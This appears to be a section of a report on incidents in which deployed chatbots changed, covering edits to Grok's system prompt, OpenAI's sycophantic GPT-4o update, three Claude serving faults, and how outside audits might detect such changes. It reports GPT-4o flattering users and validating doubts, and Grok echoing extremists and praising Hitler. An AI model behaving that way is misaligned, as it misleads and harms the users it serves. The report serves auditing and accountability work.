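Most of the details come from the companies. OpenAI published a long explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as did Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). xAI explained its incidents in posts on the social network X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the first explanation, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) quotes the second, and *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (Engadget, 2025) quotes the third.

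| Incident | What changed, and at which layer | Known reach | Who noticed | Time until the fix | Basis for the stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | One line in the system prompt | No figure published | Users who read the prompt | No figure published | The line itself and a co-founder's confirmation |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Weights, through further training | No figure published | Some testers before release, users after it | 3 days to a first fix, 5 to a full rollback | OpenAI's early assessment |
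| Grok on X, May 2025 | System prompt | No figure published | Users | A few hours | xAI's investigation |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | Old instructions that a code update brought back | No figure published | Users and xAI | 16 hours | xAI's experiments with the instructions |
| Claude, routing fault, August 2025 | Routing | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Users | 30 days | Anthropic's investigation |
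| Claude, corrupted text, August 2025 | Server settings | No figure published | Users' complaints led to the investigation | 8 days | Anthropic's investigation |
| Claude, token selection fault, August 2025 | Software that picks the next token | No figure published | As above | About 10 days for one model, 18 for another | Engineers reproduced the fault |
| Mistral-7B at Together AI, January 2026 | The whole model | All requests for that model | Together AI announced it; an outside test also raised an alarm | None needed | Together AI's changelog |

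The last row describes the swap that Chauvin and colleagues detected with border inputs. It is the only case in the table that outsiders discovered through statistical monitoring, but there is no evidence on whether the swap changed any factual answers.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, found that somebody had added the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" to its system prompt. xAI let users read its prompts, though it had not yet put them in a public archive. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the line after people pointed it out.

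This case comes closest to a targeted change. The line affected only answers that would have drawn on certain sources, and an answer can omit a source without looking odd. Users could read the prompt, so they didn't have to infer the change by comparing answers.

The next change was obvious from the bot's replies. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody altered the prompt of the reply bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, including in a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI called the change unauthorised. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also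 promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, which keeps a history of changes to files, so that the public could comment on every edit, IT-Online reports.

Two changes to Grok overlapped in July. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI edited the public prompt over the July 4 weekend so that Grok would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By July 8, users were complaining of a shift to the right, which Fortune (2025) linked to the new instructions. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, a code update had also restored a set of old instructions. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI disabled it.

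xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find out which ones mattered, and blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users.

Outsiders could not check this explanation against the public record. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. The experiments are good evidence that the old instructions contributed, but the published prompt also allowed Grok to be politically incorrect at the time. Only xAI had the complete prompt, so nobody else could test how much each part mattered.

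### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had looked good separately but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of those changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

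Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It didn't actively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a first fix, and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. By April 30, Willison (2025) was calling it a big story. An auditor who asked ChatGPT the same questions every Wednesday would have recorded no change, because the old model was in use on both April 23 and April 30.

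OpenAI had used its tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) mainly to track progress, not to block a launch. An update could therefore have made ChatGPT less accurate about settled facts without failing a test that would have stopped its release. For common knowledge, this may matter more than the flattery. OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucinations as a possible reason to hold back a release.

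### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's faults lasted much longer. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began to send 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Anthropic could not distinguish users' early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine change in how it spread requests across servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

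Chauvin and colleagues slightly compress the timeline when they describe this as a fault that went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of requests. The share was far smaller for most of those weeks, and Anthropic had already opened an investigation by late August.

Misrouting a small share of requests can still affect many people. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

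The other two faults began on August 25 and 26. One sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to an English question might contain Thai characters. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which occasionally dropped the most likely one. Whether this happened depended on batch size and on unrelated operations running before or after it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

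This last fault could in principle have changed a factual answer without any change to the model's weights. If "Marent" had a probability of 0.90 and the software lost that token, the model would write "Doss". Anthropic reports lower quality in general and doesn't mention any changed facts, so this is only an inference from how the fault worked.

Anthropic's tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company's explanation changed as it learned more. In a notice that Willison (2025) quoted on September 9, Anthropic described two faults and said the second, in token selection, had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Eight days later, in its full account, it described three faults. It confirmed that the token selection fault had affected Haiku 3.5, added Opus 3 as a probable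 case, and acknowledged that its engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4.

### Which methods would have raised an alarm

Apart from the Together AI case, the judgments here are inferences from how each method works.

Tests on API endpoints would probably have missed the Grok incidents, because the last two affected the reply bot on X, which has its own prompt. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 14 xAI endpoints and found one suspected change, in Grok 4, but nothing connects it to the bot. The GPT-4o update changed the model's weights through training, a kind of change these tests detect well in the laboratory. But OpenAI describes it as an update to ChatGPT, so a test of a dated API snapshot might have found nothing.

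An audit that checked the products themselves once a day, at a random time, could have missed the May and July incidents. If the May incident lasted four hours, the check had a one-in-six chance of falling within it. For the July incident, which lasted 16 hours, the chance was two in three.

Detection would have depended on the questions as much as the timing. In May, almost any question might have exposed the problem. In July, the bot matched the tone of the posts around it, so a polite question from a new account might well have got a normal answer. Detecting the February change would have required a question about misinformation, Musk or Trump, so a list of settled facts, such as boiling points, would probably have missed it.

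A sycophantic model, like GPT-4o after its update, might still name Marent when asked who designed the Kessel Bridge, but agree with a user who writes, "It was Doss, wasn't it?" An auditor could also include such leading questions in the baseline and track how often the model agrees with the wrong answer.

Claude's routing fault would have been hard to detect even with a large audit. Suppose an auditor asked 10,000 factual questions, and assume for illustration that the error rate was 2% on the right servers and 5% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about 80 answers would be affected, adding only two or three errors to the normal 200. If the whole audit fell within the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, there would be 48 extra errors, and a two-sample test would detect the rise about 63% of the time.

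Border inputs would not have solved this problem. Misrouting 16% of requests can shift a prompt's true answer frequencies by at most 16 percentage points, but Chauvin and colleagues' live rule required an average gap of more than 50 points lasting at least four days. A more sensitive rule with many more samples might have detected the shift, but ordinary server noise would have triggered it more often.

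An auditor should also start a new conversation for each question. With sticky routing, a hundred questions in one conversation could all reach the same faulty server, or all miss it, and would then count as little more than one observation.

The corrupted text was the easiest fault to recognise, since a simple program can look for Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. Anthropic later added tests for unexpected characters.

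### What published prompts let outsiders check

A published prompt shows which instructions a company says it gives its chatbot, and a dated history shows when they changed. Outsiders can also test the old prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters did this with Grok by applying past prompts through xAI's API and asking 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

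One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it associated the left with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version that lacked these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

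The reporters' test is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of saved answers from May and July, because the reporters changed the prompt deliberately. It confirms that small edits to a prompt can change what a chatbot presents as fact. But they ran the test through the API, so it doesn't exactly reproduce what people read on X, where the bot also receives the surrounding posts. A replay of the published prompts also couldn't include the old instructions that xAI had left out of the public history.

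The Decoder reports that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering, although its published prompt told it to consult sources from all sides on contentious topics. No instruction in the prompt accounted for these searches, so reading it would not have revealed their cause. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and therefore searched for what the company or Musk had said.

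According to the same explanation, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler". The July incident had produced web pages that changed a later model's answer to a factual question about itself. xAI responded with new prompt instructions and published them, so outsiders could at least see the remedy.

Asking a chatbot to recite its prompt is only a weak check on the published version. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, refused to reveal its prompt, Willison first treated this as a deliberate restriction. He then added that it could be a display error, and that text resembling Heavy's prompt might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search. A matching recitation is therefore weaker evidence the more widely the prompt has circulated online.

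Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts for their leading systems in late 2025. xAI's archive covered Grok's website, the bot on X and the hidden text that xAI adds to API requests. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, but they don't apply to its API and leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. An instruction in one of those descriptions could affect how Claude searches for the Kessel Bridge without appearing in the published prompts.

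Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, converted Anthropic's published system prompts into separate files with a dated history, so anyone, including an auditor, can compare two versions line by line. Outsiders still have to trust that Anthropic published every prompt it deployed.

### Why the known cases say little about subtle changes

The known cases are not a representative sample of changes to chatbots. Most became public because the answers were bizarre or unpleasant, or because quality fell so noticeably that users complained. If a chatbot started naming Doss as the designer of a regional bridge, probably no one would notice, since few people would ask about the bridge and most of them would have no reason to doubt the answer.

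Where a chatbot's answers appear also affects whether people notice a change. Replies from xAI's Grok on X are public, so thousands of people can read the same strange post, while ChatGPT and Claude mostly answer in private. So although Grok accounts for three of the seven incidents at the three companies, the count can't show that it changes more often than the other two.

Companies also decide which faults to disclose. Anthropic says that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail, but that the scope and complexity of these faults justified an exception. It also mentions an earlier fault, which engineers found in December 2024. At temperature zero, some servers occasionally dropped the most likely token, which could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Anthropic mentions this fault only because the workaround for it had been hiding the later token selection fault.

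A simple calculation shows how little the absence of known subtle cases proves. Suppose there were $N$ subtle changes to factual answers in some period, and each had an independent chance $d$ of becoming publicly known. The chance that none became known is

$$P(\text{no known cases})=(1-d)^N$$

If $d$ is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 such changes would all go unnoticed. Someone who initially thought that zero and 100 changes were equally likely should now put the probability of 100 at about 27%. If $d$ is 0.1%, that probability is 48%, close to the initial 50%. Nobody has measured $d$, and it probably varies by company and subject.

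The calculation doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. We would expect a lack of known cases if companies hid subtle changes well, but also if they never made any. Someone who suspects hidden changes needs other evidence.

Scheduled monitoring avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a user finding an answer strange. Chauvin and colleagues recorded 37 unconfirmed alarms, far more than the number of incidents companies have explained, but nobody knows whether any of them involved a changed fact.
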